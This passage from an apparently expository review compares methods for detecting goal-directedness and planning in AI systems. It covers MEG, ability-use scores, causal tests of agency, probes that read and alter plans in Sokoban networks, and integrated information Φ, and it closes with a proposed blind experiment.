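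The search can also find a different goal from the one the designers set. In a small grid world, the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. MEG for the designers' reward fell, since a larger target is easier to reach by accident. The search still found goals with high scores, because the agent headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted its path better than the designers' reward did.

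MEG can also fail to distinguish a means from an end. If a system can affect an outcome only through an earlier step, the system's MEG score is provably at least as high for that step as for the outcome.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

To tell whether a system fails for lack of ability or for lack of a goal, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has received:

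goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build tall towers. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. Its actual towers average 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block was typically off by about 10%, but the model could measure repeatedly. In a separate task, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers added the errors from that task to the true heights, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and repeated this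 10,000 times.

Three other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model had the block heights and only had to name an arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random. In the third, it had to measure the blocks too.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then started building after one measurement of each.

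The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. An encouraging prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance on the measuring task, but the model still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The scores are a poor guide to current models because Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

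This measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A system that relied on stored responses could also get a full score if it did as well on the whole task as predicted from its separate abilities.

More recent work shows how an unstated attraction can affect behaviour. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of the mazes they gave to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model reached the exit in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

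### Whether behaviour changes with its consequences

For Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, an agent is a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It usually ends up on the side it chose but sometimes slips to the other, and the cheese is usually on the right. Changing either probability changes the better choice:

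| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

In the last two cases, a mouse that chooses by outcome will switch to the left once it has had a chance to learn about the change, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right. Under suitable assumptions, experiments like these can also reveal which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

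A system must learn about the change to be an agent by this definition. The thermostat rewired to a cooler doesn't learn, so it isn't one. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished network generally does not.

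The definition is awkward for testing finished networks because it can miss a planner whose model of the world no longer updates. A fairer test would use the network's input to show it what has changed in its environment, such as a closed corridor.

Adapting doesn't prove that a system plans, either. Sheneman and colleagues' animats used feedback to learn what their actions did, but may not have predicted any outcomes.

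### Whether a system changes its own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that agents must meet but that other systems may meet too. The rule that turns a system's inputs into outputs must itself change because of the system's own activity. They distinguish three classes:

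| Class | How it responds | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts to the present input, without memory | A simple thermostat |
| II | Has memory but follows a fixed rule | A memristor, whose electrical resistance depends on past current |
| III | Has memory and a rule that changes with its own activity | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

In Class III, the output is T_t(input) plus noise, where T_t is the current rule. The next rule, T_t+1, depends on T_t and the output. When the researchers fed each device a repeating signal and plotted output against input, the thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines, the ordinary memristor's points retraced one loop, and the adaptive memristor's points formed a loop that drifted.

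The boundary between the last two classes depends on what counts as the rule. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, so it could be treated as part of the device's memory, which would put the device in Class II. Neural networks have the same problem. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks under Class III, but after training, a standard recurrent network has fixed weights and only its state changes. A feedforward planner with fixed weights would also fail the Class III condition, so checking Φ against this hierarchy could repeat Φ's error of excluding such planners.

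### Finding a plan and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on a recurrent network that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game.

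For each square, one probe read the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and another read the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes revealed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before moving, and in some examples the network replaced a route that wouldn't work.

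To test whether these routes guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels of each of two types, with a short and a long route to choose from. They changed the network's activity by adding vectors taken from the probes:

new activity at a square = old activity + vector for the desired direction

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and one direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size:

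| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network at random sometimes worked, but the gap in the third layer is far too large for disturbance alone to explain. The network also had to work out most of the long route itself. This is strong evidence of goal-directed processing, although the researchers changed only the route, not the final goal of getting the boxes onto the targets.

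*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) adds support from levels that a player can't solve by taking the nearest gain. Replacing the network's final decision stage with probes let it handle puzzles larger than the 10 × 10 grids used in training, so the decoded directions seem to contain enough of the plan to play from.

Bush and colleagues also studied a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. Its decoded plans for the boxes improved until about the tenth block, and changing plans in the first block redirected its play. The evidence is preliminary, and the network had a working plan by the tenth block in only two of the four examples they illustrate. If the finding holds, this trained network plans with a causal Φ of zero.

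Reading a goal can be much easier than changing it. In Arghal and colleagues' language model, a probe located the exit to within two squares on average. The researchers then replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a maze with the exit or the agent in a different place. This did not change the model's chosen move in any of 456 runs. Replacing the activity in every layer did change the move, but this comes close to showing the model the other maze. A probe can therefore find information about a goal without showing where, or even whether, the network uses it.

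### Direct tests compared with Φ

| Method | Needs a goal in advance? | Identifies the goal? | Access needed | Cost | Known false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | A utility function or a set of outcomes to search | The best predictor, possibly only a means | Behaviour, and an environment for trying other policies | Low in small grids, possibly infeasible in large settings | High for reflexes, low if the right outcome is missing |
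| Use of abilities | Yes | No, it tests the given goal | Results on tasks and subtasks | Many runs per task | Can be high for stored responses |
| Adapting to new consequences | No, but needs a list of variables | Yes, if it is on the list | Control over how the environment works | Repeated experiments | Misses some fixed planners, accepts trial-and-error learning |
| Information-processing class | No | No | Inputs and outputs over time | Low for simple devices | Excludes fixed planners |
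| Decoding and changing plans | Needs concepts to look for | Sometimes | Internal activity and the ability to change it | Probes and specially built tests | Can find unused information or miss unexpected concepts |
| Causal Φ | No | No | Full transition probabilities | Usually exponential | Zero for feedforward planners, high for some networks that do nothing |
| Statistical Φ | No | No | Recorded activity | Low after averaging | High for some untrained networks and for slow drift |

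Φ's advantage over trained probes is that researchers can use it without first thinking of the goals a network might have. If Φ were reliably higher in networks that plan, engineers could use it to decide which networks to examine more closely, even though it wouldn't identify those networks' goals.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test this, researchers could compare networks that make the same moves in familiar mazes but choose them differently. Four types would separate planning from loops:

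| | With loops | Without loops |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Recurrent planner | Unrolled copy of the planner |
| Uses stored responses | Recurrent network that looks up moves | Feedforward lookup network |

Each network would also need untrained controls, including some with weights of the same typical size. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. **Match the networks.** Researchers build the lookup networks by hand, because a network trained to imitate a planner might learn to plan. They match the networks' size and memory as closely as possible.
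2. **Label them without using Φ.** They close a familiar corridor, show the change in the input, and see which networks find another route without retraining. They then alter the predicted outcomes inside the supposed planners and check whether the moves change. They leave out any network for which the two tests disagree.
3. **Fix the method.** Before seeing any results, they choose the version of Φ, the units, the time step and the rule for cutting the network.
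4. **Measure blind.** A second team receives the networks in random order, without labels, and computes Φ while replaying the same inputs to all of them.
5. **Compare the scores.** The researchers reveal the labels and check whether planners score higher than their matched lookup networks, and whether the untrained controls show the same difference.

Causal Φ is zero for both planners and lookup networks without loops, so the main test is to compare the two types with loops. If recurrent planners scored higher than recurrent lookup networks and the controls showed no such gap, Φ would have passed a serious test. If both types scored about the same, loops would be the more likely explanation for a high score.

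With 40 independent pairs, a measure unrelated to planning would rank the planner higher in 27 or more about 2% of the time. A measure that ranked 27 pairs correctly would still be a poor diagnostic, because it would get nearly a third of them wrong.

Network size is the main practical obstacle. For most networks, exact causal Φ can be computed only up to about ten on-off units, and a maze task simple enough for a network that small has few unfamiliar situations in which to distinguish planning from lookup. Bush and colleagues' main agent has 6,144 values in its cell states alone, so testing it would require statistical Φ and probably some averaging.

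Three earlier studies each carried out only part of this design. Albantakis compared equally successful animats with different wiring, but didn't sort them into planners and non-planners. Langer and colleagues studied only agents that planned. Pae included untrained controls, but didn't establish which agents planned. The two kinds of Sokoban player could serve as the planners with and without loops, but researchers would still have to build lookup networks that match their play.
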